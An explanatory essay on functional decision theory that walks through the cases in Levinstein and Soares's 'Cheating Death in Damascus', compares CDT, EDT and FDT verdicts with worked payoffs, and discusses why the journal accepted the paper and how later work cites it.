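A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when she compares her options, because nothing she does now can affect it. If she is sure she will stay, she is also sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth $0, fleeing is worth $999, and she should flee. But if she is sure she will flee, she is sure that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying is worth $1,000, fleeing loses her $1, and she should stay. Whichever plan she settles on, she then has a reason to abandon it.

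Neither city passes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's ratification test, under which an agent should choose an act only if it still looks best once she supposes that she has decided on it.

James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, drawing on work by Brian Skyrms, have the agent deliberate in stages instead. Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 to her and fleeing $899. She knows she tends to do what she values most, so this result is evidence that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will flee, recalculates, and continues until she has no reason to change her mind. If *p* is her probability of staying, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *p*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *p* − $1. The two are equal when *p* is 0.5005.

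This determines what she should believe at the end of deliberation, but causal decision theorists disagree about what she should then do. Joyce says she may go to either city. Arntzenius thinks CDT gives her no further guidance, which Levinstein and Soares find unattractive because they want a decision theory to guide action. They treat the two proposals as similar enough for their purposes, but Plommer argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) that a proposal by Arntzenius and Wallace often relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

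Levinstein and Soares assume that the agent can toss a mental coin whose odds match her final beliefs. She stays slightly more than half the time and flees the rest. She can't predict how the coin will land, but Death can, so she always dies. Whenever she flees, she pays $1 despite knowing in advance that fleeing won't save her.

An FDT agent stays, because her graph differs from the CDT agent's. In the CDT agent's graph, her predisposition affects both her act and Death's prediction, but she evaluates an act by setting it directly, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The FDT agent's graph has a node for the output of her decision procedure, with arrows to both her act and Death's location, and she sets that node. Levinstein and Soares's slogan for this is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." If the output is "flee", Death is in Aleppo and she dies $1 poorer. If it is "stay",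 she still dies but keeps the dollar.

The anonymous reader in MIRI's published exchange with Soares suspected that the problem couldn't arise for a CDT agent, because either Death will sometimes miss her, or she will have false beliefs about what she is going to do, or she won't choose the best response to her beliefs. Soares answered that this assumes CDT's notion of a best response. By FDT's standard, an agent can know that she will stay, know that Death will find her, and still respond as well as possible. He admitted that CDT's basic equation has no solution here, so a machine that followed it literally would crash or loop forever. He also admitted that the article should have said this more explicitly.

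### A coin that Death can't predict

A causal decision theorist may not worry much about losing a dollar. The article's next case, Random Coin, changes the numbers in Ahmed's Dicing with Death. Fleeing is now free, the coin costs $1, and Death has foreseen whether you will buy it.

Let *q* be the probability that Death is in Damascus. To a CDT agent, staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − *q*) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *q*. These values sum to $1,000, so at least one is $500 or more. The coin costs $1 and sends her to the safe city half the time, wherever Death is, so it is worth $500 − $1 = $499 and she never buys it. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even firm defenders of CDT would behave like this if they really met Death.

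An FDT agent buys the coin. If her procedure outputs "stay" or "flee", Death is in the same city and she gets nothing, while buying is worth $499. An EDT agent buys it too, because buying is good evidence of a chance to survive. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) reaches the same verdict for EDT in a formal model of a similar case.

In his reply to Ahmed, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz works out how the two theories do depending on whether Death can foresee the coin, and whether he can foresee what breaks the tie for an undecided CDT agent. He values survival at 10 and death at 0, and the coin costs a small fee *d*. The average payoffs are:

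| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| The coin but not the tie-break | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break but not the coin | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better whenever Death can't foresee the tie-break. EDT does better only if he can foresee the tie-break but not the coin toss, as Ahmed's argument requires. Levinstein and Soares stipulate that Death can foresee any mental coin toss, since otherwise he wouldn't be the near-perfect predictor of the original story.

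Even in that version, Schwarz denies that CDT tells the agent to remain undecided, because if she does, she can be sure that she will die, and every definite option looks better. His view that CDT endorses none of her options is a good answer to the charge that it advises against the coin. But she still has to do something, and Levinstein and Soares reject the view that CDT has no verdict here, since it would then not be a general theory of rational action. Ranking the unstable choices, with the coin as the best, would give CDT a verdict, but Schwarz offers this only as a possible addition to the theory.

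In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu (2018) accepts Ahmed's calculations but doubts that the story is coherent. If the agent can't know how her deliberation will end, it is hard to see how Death could. He might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never faced anything like this, and a simulation of her reasoning would end in the same indecision. Lu grants that there could be other explanations, and one seems easy to find. Whatever finally tips her towards one city may be a deterministic process in her brain that Death can observe but she can't, as with Levinstein and Soares's mental coin.

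Lu also argues that our intuition about the coin comes from confusing two situations. A footballer is taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of them, and she has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. If the goalkeeper predicts her shot by watching her muscles as she kicks, she should obviously use the gadget. But if he predicts it as soon as she walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks she should leave the gadget alone, because it can't affect which way he will dive. Lu thinks Death is like this second goalkeeper.

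But if the goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, a player who uses the gadget will score on about 50 shots in 100 instead of 1. People who would buy Death's coin would probably use the gadget too, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade them.

Yudkowsky and Soares had mentioned that someone could use this weakness to take money from CDT agents repeatedly, but they didn't show how. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* describes a related case without Death. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Since she predicted that the buyer would take at most one box, at least one box contains $3, and the buyer must think that at least one of them has a 50% chance or better of containing it. A CDT agent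 values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But whichever box the buyer chooses is empty 75% of the time, so it returns $0.75 on average, for an average loss of $0.25. As with Death, this assumes that the buyer can't make her choice unpredictable by randomising.

### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares concede in a footnote that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. They intend Death on Olympus as a counterexample to every standard version. In this case, you can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has predicted where you will be. If you escape him, you become immortal, worth $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk to the gods, worth $1,501. After subtracting the $1,001 fee, dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

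| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

This is the case where the best act, according to Levinstein and Soares, is causally dominated. Wherever Death is, either city is better than Olympus, so a CDT agent won't climb. She ends up in one of the cities, where she dies and gets nothing. An FDT agent sees that Death will be wherever her procedure sends her, so she climbs and gets $500. An EDT agent also climbs, but Levinstein and Soares think she does so for the wrong reason, because she would rely on any correlation in the same way, even a spurious one.

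What this adds to Newcomb's problem is less clear. Without Aleppo, Damascus is better than Olympus by $1 if Death expects you in Damascus and by $500 if he expects you on Olympus. But people who stay in Damascus get nothing, while people who climb get $500. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with staying in Damascus in place of two-boxing. A two-boxer can say that a climber who finds Death on the summit would have become immortal if she had stayed at home. Levinstein and Soares excluded Newcomb's problem from their evidence because intuitions about it differ, so they need a reason to expect more agreement here.

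One possible reason is that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can be content with her choice. On Olympus, CDT rules out climbing, but as soon as the agent settles on one city, the other looks better. Another possible reason is that a choice that leads to certain death may be harder to defend. Neither reason is likely to persuade someone who thinks choosing a dominated act is always irrational. Levinstein and Soares know of only one possible exception among causal theories, Wolfgang Spohn's unusual version, which also recommends one-boxing.

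Schwarz's way of ranking unstable choices would also favour the climb, because someone who has settled on Olympus expects $500, while someone who has settled on a city expects nothing. Schwarz doesn't discuss this case in his post. But a causal decision theorist who uses his ranking to recommend the random coin would have to explain why it shouldn't also lead her to choose a dominated act.

### Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

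The revised article has two more cases. Neither is the "asteroids" dilemma that MIRI's 2017 announcement also mentions. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without them, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and you would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Egan presented this as a counterexample to CDT, but Levinstein and Soares think Joyce's version of CDT gets it nearly right. The more likely the agent thinks she is to press the button, the more likely she thinks it is that she is a psychopath, and the less she wants to press it. She ends up almost certain that she won't, with a small chance that she will. An FDT agent never presses it, provided that being a psychopath means being disposed to act in certain ways. The output of her decision procedure then affects both whether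 she presses the button and whether she is a psychopath. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that there are other ways to model the case. If psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning, they would treat the case like Murder Lesion.

Joyce discussed Murder Lesion at length, and Levinstein and Soares take it up as an alleged counterexample to FDT. You are pointing a gun at a despot, and you care only about how your country will fare. Killing him is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0. Shooting and missing is worth −30, because he will make life much worse for everyone. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that strengthens people's nerve but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

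At the start, a CDT agent thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is therefore worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she leans towards it. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so her inclination is evidence that she has it too, and shooting begins to look worse. Her deliberation settles when she gives the lesion a probability of 25%, because shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0.

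Levinstein and Soares say that she will then shoot with a probability of 25%, however strong the correlation is. That is a mistake unless the correlation is perfect, because 25% is her probability of having the lesion, not of shooting. If her act is as good a sign of the lesion as it is in the rest of the population, she shoots with a probability of 9/28, or about 32%. Their objection still holds, because she loses about 5.4 on average, whereas someone who never shoots loses nothing. With a perfect correlation she loses 7.5, as they say.

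Levinstein and Soares consider the objection that FDT gives the same bad advice, since one could take the CDT agent's graph and replace her act with the output of the FDT procedure. They recognise that if this were right, CDT's failure here couldn't be due to ignoring subjunctive dependence. They reply that the graph would be impossible. It would contain an arrow from the lesion to the procedure's output, but a fixed function has the same output for the same inputs whether or not the person running it has a lesion. The lesion must therefore influence people in some other way, which Joyce's description leaves open.

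Levinstein and Soares suggest one way to fill in the details. Everyone is born with one of two routines, an automatic shooter or an automatic abstainer, depending partly on the lesion. The routine acts by itself with probability *y*, and otherwise the person does what FDT recommends. The recommendation matters only when the routine doesn't take over, and the probability of the lesion is still 20% in those cases. Recommending "shoot" is therefore worth (1 − *y*) × 2 more than recommending "abstain", so the FDT agent shoots. They accept that shooters may do worse on average than non-shooters, but attribute this to factors that FDT's recommendation can't affect.

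This version doesn't show an advantage for FDT over CDT. A CDT agent who knew that her routine hadn't taken over would also think she had a 20% chance of having the lesion, and would also shoot. The statistics also work only if FDT recommends abstaining. If everyone follows FDT and it recommends shooting, no value of *y* and no division of the routines makes 80% of people with the lesion shoot but only 10% of the others. In a footnote to the published exchange, MIRI acknowledged that on some fairly natural readings of Murder Lesion, FDT "forces a contradiction", and said that the article left these readings out. The case is therefore more a test of how to model FDT than evidence for it.

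### XOR Blackmail

EDT recommends the act that Levinstein and Soares favour in Random Coin and on Olympus, so they need a different problem to argue against it. Soares and Fallenstein introduced one, Evidential Blackmail, in 2015. It involved an AI system that traded on the stock market and assigned a 0.4% probability to a scandal costing it $150 million. XOR Blackmail is the same kind of problem, with termites instead of a scandal. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two things is true.) The honest predictor's letter asks the homeowner for $1,000, and she receives the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

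An EDT agent who receives the letter pays to avoid bad news, since refusing would mean that she has termites. But paying has no effect on whether she has them.

The effect of paying becomes clearer if we look at what happens to each kind of homeowner:

| | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

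Being willing to pay affects when the letter arrives but not how common termites are. If one house in a hundred has them, a homeowner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000.

Levinstein and Soares calculate this slightly differently. They value the output "pay" at −$1,001,000 × P(termites) − $1,000 × P(no termites), as if a homeowner with termites would also pay the $1,000. But an honest and accurate predictor never sends a letter to someone who has termites and would pay, so that homeowner loses only $1,000,000. Soares had calculated this correctly in the MIRI exchange. The error doesn't change the result, because refusing is better on either calculation as long as she might not have termites. It illustrates Schwarz's complaint about acts and outputs, since the article's formula is correct only if an agent whose procedure outputs "pay" actually pays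 in every possible situation.

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose a homeowner with termites has received the letter and refused. If she is a CDT agent, she thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had termites and received the letter, and would have lost another $1,000. An infallible predictor would then have been wrong. If she is an FDT agent, she thinks that she would have had termites but no letter.

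The anonymous reader in the MIRI exchange came close to defending EDT, accepting that the best strategy at the start is never to pay, but thought that someone who knows she will receive the letter does best to pay. Soares disagreed, because someone who pays is just "burning $1000" whatever she has learned. The reader was also suspicious of perfect predictors. Soares replied that the example works with 99% accuracy, and probably even with 51% if termites are sufficiently expensive. He is right about 51% if the homeowner initially thinks termites are as likely as not. Once she gets the letter, her chance of having termites is 49% if she pays and 51% if she refuses. An EDT agent values that difference at $20,000, so she still pays the $1,000.

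Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither ratification nor the tickle defence can rescue EDT here, because the agent pays even if she knows she will.

Whether ratification fails depends on what the predictor foresees. Suppose he foresees the homeowner's decision, and she has decided to pay. She can then infer from the letter that she has no termites. If she failed to carry out her decision, she would save $1,000, so paying isn't ratifiable. Refusing is ratifiable, because once she has decided to refuse, she can be sure that she has termites, and paying would only add to her losses. But the letter's wording suggests that he foresees whether she actually hands over the money. In that case, changing her mind at the last moment would still be evidence of termites, so an EDT agent who has decided to pay has no reason to reconsider.

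No one seems to have published a defence of paying in XOR Blackmail. Levinstein later looked for a stronger case against EDT. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a prisoner, John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or a green light. The light is red 90% of the time if he is going to be tortured and 10% of the time if he isn't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

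If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may be looking at a red light that he rigged earlier, so Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his chance of torture is about 87%. (They make one light bright and the other dim to avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are indistinguishable.) An EDT agent therefore pays, even though people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Paying only makes red lights more common, which makes each one weaker evidence of torture.

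This case has two advantages over XOR Blackmail. John needs to predict only himself, and he directly tampers with the signal he will receive. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that requiring ratifiability would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they are sceptical of the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option, as in Death in Damascus.

### What FDT still needs

Like the main paper on FDT, "Cheating Death in Damascus" concedes that the theory still lacks a full account of logical counterfactuals. Levinstein and Soares add that it needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough to count as dependent on each other. If a predictor uses a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent's reasoning, her forecast should still change when the agent imagines a different output, but they have no general rule for when it should or by how much. They leave both problems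 to future work because they think the dependencies are clear in all of their examples.

The second problem matters even in simple cases. Levinstein and Soares imagine a version of Newcomb's problem where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent should take both boxes, because her decision procedure has no influence on the forecast. Yet when they discuss Random Coin, they allow that Death may look up an agent's location in an appointment book without knowing how she thinks. They say that if she believes the book reliably predicts where she will be, then its contents depend on her procedure.

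A reliable appointment book counts as depending on the agent's decision, while a forecast based on eye colour does not, even if most such forecasts are right. Levinstein and Soares could reply that eye colour reliably predicts what other people will choose but not what an FDT agent who is free to choose either way will do, whereas Death's book is reliable about her in particular. They suggest that an agent can partly work out such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. But an EDT agent uses the same probabilities, and FDT was supposed to add a way of telling which correlations to trust. In their examples, Levinstein and Soares can stipulate these dependencies by drawing the graph. An agent who knows only that a predictor has usually been right would have to find out why before she could apply FDT.

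## Why was this paper accepted when the other was not?

*The Journal of Philosophy*'s referee reports on "Cheating Death in Damascus" are not public, so its editors' reasons for accepting this article, when another journal's editors rejected the main paper on FDT, can only be inferred from the texts and their history.

### From workshop to journal

Soares and Levinstein presented the paper in Seattle in late May 2017. MIRI announced its acceptance two and a half years later, on 25 November 2019, in the *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), which described the journal as "previously voted the second-highest-quality journal in philosophy". The journal published the paper in May 2020 (volume 117, issue 5, pages 237 to 266). It isn't publicly known how long the journal had the paper, or whether another journal had rejected it first.

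Soares is listed first on the workshop paper, and Levinstein is listed first in the journal. The journal's order is alphabetical, so it is weak evidence of who did more of the work.

### What changed in the text

In the abstract of the 2017 version, Levinstein and Soares wrote that EDT and CDT "both face fatal counterexamples", and ended by noting that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Both passages were still there in an anonymised manuscript from 2019. In the abstract that the journal printed, Levinstein and Soares dropped the word "fatal" and the closing note, and left the rest almost word for word the same. The printed abstract is more modest about the rival theories, but anyone who reads only the abstract won't learn about the largest gap in FDT. Levinstein and Soares may have made these cuts just to save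 space.

The body of the paper became franker about that gap. In 2017, Levinstein and Soares concluded that FDT could not be generally successful until someone developed a theory of logical impossibility. In the 2019 manuscript, they say that FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects" without an account of how to reason about tautologies and contradictions, or a reformulation that avoids the need for one. They still call EDT "fatally flawed".

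The most important change concerns predictors. In 2017, Levinstein and Soares said that good predictors use the same decision procedure as the agent, or a similar one, and that the predictor in Newcomb's problem "must therefore run an algorithm" closely correlated with hers. That is false, because someone could predict well from a trait that merely correlates with people's choices, as in the eye-colour example they added later. In the 2019 manuscript, running a copy of the agent is only one way for Death to make his forecast, which just has to depend somehow on the output of the agent's decision procedure. This is more defensible, but it makes the missing account of dependence more important.

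Levinstein and Soares also rewrote the argument about what a CDT agent does when Death is coming for her. In both versions, she tosses a mental coin whose odds match her final beliefs. The 2017 argument was partly about calibration. If she is often in such situations and expects to stay about half the time, she should actually stay about half the time. But she could do that without a coin, by staying on some occasions and fleeing on others. The 2019 argument is that any other coin would give her a reason to change her mind. If she plans to use one that keeps her in Damascus 60% of the time, she thinks Death has a 60% chance of being there, so fleeing is worth $599 and staying $400. (A footnote in the manuscript mistakenly says that staying would look better.) They also now acknowledge that decision theorists don't normally assume that a predictor can foresee the result of such a coin toss.

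The formal parts grew too. The 2017 definition used suppositions about what FDT outputs, which fits only agents who already follow FDT. The 2019 manuscript starts from a more general function, "MyAlgorithm", which stands for whatever decision procedure the agent uses, and then turns to agents who follow FDT. Levinstein and Soares also corrected the causal graph for XOR Blackmail, the case of the termites and the honest predictor. The old graph had no variable for the homeowner's predisposition to pay, although the predictor bases his letter on it.

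A footnote adds an equation for an agent who doesn't know which graph describes her situation:

U(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ P(Gᵢ) · P(s | doᵢ(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

Here each Gᵢ is a possible graph, *s* is a state of the world, and o[a, s] is the outcome of act *a* in that state. The agent calculates the value of an act on each graph and weights the results by how likely she thinks each graph is. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she gives probability *r* to the predictor having modelled her reasoning and 1 − *r* to his having looked only at her eyes. If he modelled her reasoning, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. If he looked only at her eyes, taking both is worth $1,000 more. She should therefore take one box if *r* is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. So an FDT agent can act without knowing how a predictor works, as long as she can list the possibilities and draw a graph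 for each.

The 2019 manuscript cites nearly the same literature as the 2017 workshop paper. Apart from the references that Levinstein and Soares redacted to stay anonymous, it adds only Brian Skyrms's *Causal Necessity* (1980) and replaces one 1984 paper by Ellery Eells with another. The redactions gave limited protection because the title had not changed, and anyone who searched for it could have found the workshop paper with both names on it.

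A specialist referee might have asked for many of these changes, but Levinstein and Soares could equally have made them on their own initiative or after comments at the workshop. Schwarz had also published his report on the other paper by then, although nothing in the manuscript shows that they used it.

### The two papers side by side

Schwarz's six complaints about the main paper are a convenient basis for comparison, although the referees for *The Journal of Philosophy* may have had quite different concerns.

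| Schwarz's complaint about the rejected paper | The same point in the 2019 manuscript |
|---|---|
| 1. Confusion between acts and outputs | A clear instruction to evaluate outputs, but some sentences about what would happen "if she fled" |
| 2. Too little about impossible suppositions | An admission that no full theory exists, and no attempt to supply one |
| 3. An unproved claim about Joyce's theorem | No such claim |
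| 4. The claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals | A similar claim in the abstract, but no general claim about "fair" dilemmas |
| 5. No comparison with Fisher and Gauthier | A citation of Gauthier without discussion, and nothing on Fisher |
| 6. Long and mistaken criticisms of EDT and CDT | About two pages on EDT, and a detailed treatment of Joyce's version of CDT |

Neither paper explains how to reason about impossible suppositions, and both treat Fisher and Gauthier thinly, so neither fault alone can account for the different outcomes. If the journal's referees noticed these faults, they didn't consider them serious enough to prevent publication.

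A more promising explanation is that the accepted paper tries to do less. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that FDT gets more utility in every fair dilemma, never assigns negative value to information, makes binding oneself in advance unnecessary, and inherits a representation theorem. A referee can object to each of these claims separately. Levinstein and Soares give some counterexamples to the two leading theories, then present what they call a sketch of a third, "to be fully developed over the course of a series of papers". Calling it a sketch gives them some excuse for leaving the foundations for later. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have that excuse, because their paper was meant to be the main statement of the theory.

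Levinstein and Soares also leave out FDT's least popular advice, though the theory still gives it. None of their cases requires an agent to leave behind $1,000 she can see next to a full box, or to let a blackmailer ruin her when she could have paid him off. In XOR Blackmail, CDT also recommends refusing to pay. A referee who shared Schwarz's opinion of the theory would have found little in the article to call "insane". The omission seems partly deliberate. In a footnote to the 2017 version, they say that their favoured form of FDT differs from CDT in a few more important ways, and refer readers to Wei Dai's original post on updateless decision theory.

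The article is also useful to people who reject FDT. Causal decision theorists were already arguing about unstable cases like Death in Damascus, and Levinstein and Soares work through a numerical example of Joyce's model of deliberation before criticising it. Death on Olympus, where they recommend a causally dominated act, is a new puzzle for that debate whether or not FDT is the right response to it. The main paper also has new examples and discusses Joyce, but Schwarz thought its criticisms of other theories contained little that was both new and correct.

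Even so, a demanding referee could have raised some of Schwarz's objections to the accepted paper. In Murder Lesion, the case of the shaky assassin, Levinstein and Soares count predictably poor results against CDT but excuse them in FDT agents who shoot. A causal decision theorist makes much the same excuse for the empty box in Newcomb's problem. So the accepted paper also needs a standard for which losses count against a theory, but it doesn't provide one.

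The remaining obvious difference is that Levinstein co-wrote the accepted paper. His University of Illinois profile lists postdoctoral positions at Oxford and Bristol, and specialties including formal epistemology, decision theory and philosophy of science. Someone with this training would know which disputes are active and what a referee is likely to demand. That could explain the narrower argument and the closer attention to Joyce, but we can't separate his contribution from Soares's. If the referees read an anonymised manuscript, his name and job shouldn't have directly affected their decision. Soares co-wrote both papers, so having a MIRI researcher without an academic post as an author was clearly not enough to get a paper rejected.

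Chance could also have made the difference. Different editors might have given the main paper the further round of revision that Schwarz recommended, and at journals that accept only a few papers in a hundred, two submissions of similar quality will often get different decisions. Still, the two papers differ enough that luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The accepted paper is better suited to a philosophy journal, mainly because it makes fewer claims and starts from a problem that causal decision theorists already recognised.

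### Does Levinstein believe it?

The University of Illinois profile calls Levinstein a proponent "(on some days)" of functional decision theory. It is undated, but it describes him as an assistant professor on leave with a Mellon grant. Winans reported in March 2022 that Levinstein had recently received that grant (*Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence*), so the profile probably dates from around then. The university now lists him as an associate professor.

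In the interview with Winans, Levinstein said, "You can kind of think of yourself as implementing a decision procedure". FDT starts from this idea, but he didn't mention the theory, and a causal decision theorist could agree with him.

Levinstein's clearest published comments on FDT are in his later paper with Yoaav Isaacs about the prisoner and the red light. They separate the factors that an agent influences from those that she doesn't. They say that FDT's formula for expected utility looks just like CDT's, except that FDT counts a factor as influenced if it depends on the agent's decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore counts the contents of box B as influenced by the agent, while CDT does not.

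Isaacs and Levinstein use this to defend FDT against one charge. David Lewis had accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and they argue that an FDT agent can take one box without managing the news. But they introduce the point with "Whatever the merits or demerits of FDT". They expect causal decision theorists to complain that FDT gives the wrong verdicts, relies on the wrong counterfactuals and perhaps has "bad metaphysics", and they don't answer these complaints. They also write about "functional decision theorists" in the third person. They seem to be trying to describe FDT accurately rather than argue for it.

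In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog joked that only one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, accepts FDT. The blogger later corrected the essay to say that Levinstein doesn't adopt the theory, but gave no source. Levinstein doesn't appear to have published a statement accepting or rejecting FDT. The correction fits the tone of his paper with Isaacs, and it is compatible with the profile, since a person can find a theory attractive on some days without adopting it. It is therefore safest to call him a co-author of a defence of FDT, not a current adherent.

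### What the journal's acceptance means

Publication in *The Journal of Philosophy* is good evidence that experts thought the article made a contribution worth other philosophers' time and argued for it competently. That is an achievement for a theory that began on a forum, and it makes it hard to claim that FDT is too confused to discuss in a serious journal. It doesn't show that the referees believed the theory. Schwarz judged the main paper's quality separately from whether he believed its theory, and other referees can do the same. Philosophy journals regularly publish arguments for incompatible views, including attacks on CDT and defences of it.

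Referees don't check every calculation either. The 2019 manuscript already contained the slip about the 60% coin, the 25% figure in Murder Lesion and the extra $1,000 in the XOR Blackmail sum, and the last two were also in the workshop version. None of them changes a verdict, which may be why they weren't corrected in two years of revision.

The acceptance also covers only what is in the article. When MIRI announced the workshop version in 2017, it called FDT an elegant account of rational action "for the full gamut of known decision problems". Levinstein and Soares claim much less and say that the theory is incomplete. The article doesn't use the main paper's arguments about fairness, information or Joyce's theorem, so its acceptance doesn't support them. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says he had read both the main paper and a revised version of "Cheating Death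 in Damascus", and he still rejected FDT.

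## Who has cited the theory in academic work since?

Later authors cite several different versions of the two papers, so it is hard to measure the papers' influence by counting citations. Lu cites the 2017 versions of both, which predate the journal article. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a preprint on cooperation between players who can see each other's strategies, dates the main paper to 2017. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, dates it to 2018, the year it was revised. A citation index may merge these versions or list them separately. Coverage also differs, since Google Scholar counts preprints and student theses along with journal articles, while PhilPapers concentrates on philosophy. A high total in Google Scholar therefore wouldn't show that philosophers had taken up the theory, and how the citing authors use it is more informative.

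| Work | Where it appeared | What it does with FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Lu (2018) | Undergraduate dissertation | Mentions both papers in a footnote |
| Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) | Philosophy journal | Compares FDT with CDT without defending either |
| *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) | Preprint | Uses FDT to model a group of altruists |
| *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020, revised 2021) | Economics preprint | Develops and defends FDT |
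| Neal (2026) | Preprint | Criticises FDT |

The one journal article in the table is weak evidence that the theory has spread, because Levinstein also co-wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus".

### Mentions and borrowings

Lu's footnote lists four works that refer to Ahmed's Dicing with Death, the case of the coin that Death can't predict. Two are the MIRI papers, and the others are by Greene and Gallow. Lu says that all but Greene's propose an alternative theory that "purports to 'fix' the problem with CDT". Lu's dissertation aims to show that CDT doesn't need fixing, so FDT matters to it only as a sign that others had accepted Ahmed's conclusion. The footnote still places MIRI's work in an existing debate, alongside papers by academic philosophers.

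The altruists in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* depend more on the theory. In an ordinary dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the division. Here, "authors" choose strategies for a whole population of players. An author who cares only about her own payoff takes everyone else's strategies as given and picks the best response. The preprint uses FDT to describe a different way of choosing, in which authors of the same type reason alike, so each can treat her choice as settling what the whole type does. A large enough bloc of altruists can then take into account how all the other authors will respond to it, including in rounds its members never play.

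Such a bloc does badly if it is generous to everyone, because self-interested authors respond with strategies that exploit it and nothing deters them. It does better if it is generous only under certain conditions. The analysis of individual authors also favours conditional altruism, and the preprint treats this agreement as a finding in its own right because the two analyses use different decision theories and different mathematics.

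That conclusion would hold even if FDT were false. A group of altruists who had signed a contract to choose together would face the same calculation, and a causal decision theorist could advise them on it. FDT gives people a reason to act as a bloc without a contract, which is useful in a model even if FDT is not the right account of rationality.

### FDT in an evolving population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, by Topper, tries more directly to develop the theory. Topper argues that FDT does well in standard game theory problems as well as Newcomb-like ones, and that it has implications for human behaviour. The paper also makes the theory more concrete by simulating an evolutionary environment in which FDT agents compete with agents who follow other theories.

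The outcome of any such contest depends heavily on who meets whom and what they know about each other. In a population split evenly between FDT and CDT agents, with the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma, CDT agents always defect. If everyone can tell which theory an opponent follows, FDT agents cooperate only with each other. If nobody can tell, an FDT agent expects $500,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, so she cooperates with everyone.

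A third possibility is that people can't recognise each other but mostly meet their own kind. Suppose the population is split into two equal groups, one with 90% FDT agents and the other with 10%, and each person plays only within her group.

| How the players meet | FDT agents' average | CDT agents' average |
|---|---|---|
| At random, knowing each other's theory | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| At random, not knowing it | $500,000 | $501,000 |
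| Within the two groups, not knowing it | $820,000 | $181,000 |

In the second row, the CDT agents are $1,000 ahead. If richer agents leave more descendants, CDT will spread until only about one agent in a thousand follows FDT. At that point, FDT agents expect no more from cooperating than from defecting. Once they stop cooperating, everyone gets $1,000, so the CDT agents lose their lead. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 post had found a similar weakness in TDT.

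Neal makes the same point about people who cooperate for whatever reason. He imagines would-be embezzlers who happen to be paired up at vulnerable companies. Each can cooperate by leaving a $1,000,000 payment to the other in place, or defect by canceling it and taking $1,000 for herself. If the pairing is random, those who cooperate end up $1,000 worse off on average. Cooperators can come out ahead if the embezzlers belong to groups with different rates of cooperation and each pair comes from a single group. Neal still thinks each embezzler should defect, because she can't control which group she belongs to.

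The third row shows what he means. In both groups, the CDT agents earn $1,000 more than the FDT agents around them. FDT agents earn more on average only because most of them live where cooperation is common. Someone designing a whole population would have good reason to prefer FDT here, but a causal decision theorist will say that each member would still gain by defecting. An evolutionary simulation can help answer Schwarz's engineering question of which rule to build into an agent, but it can't show which of these two standards is right.

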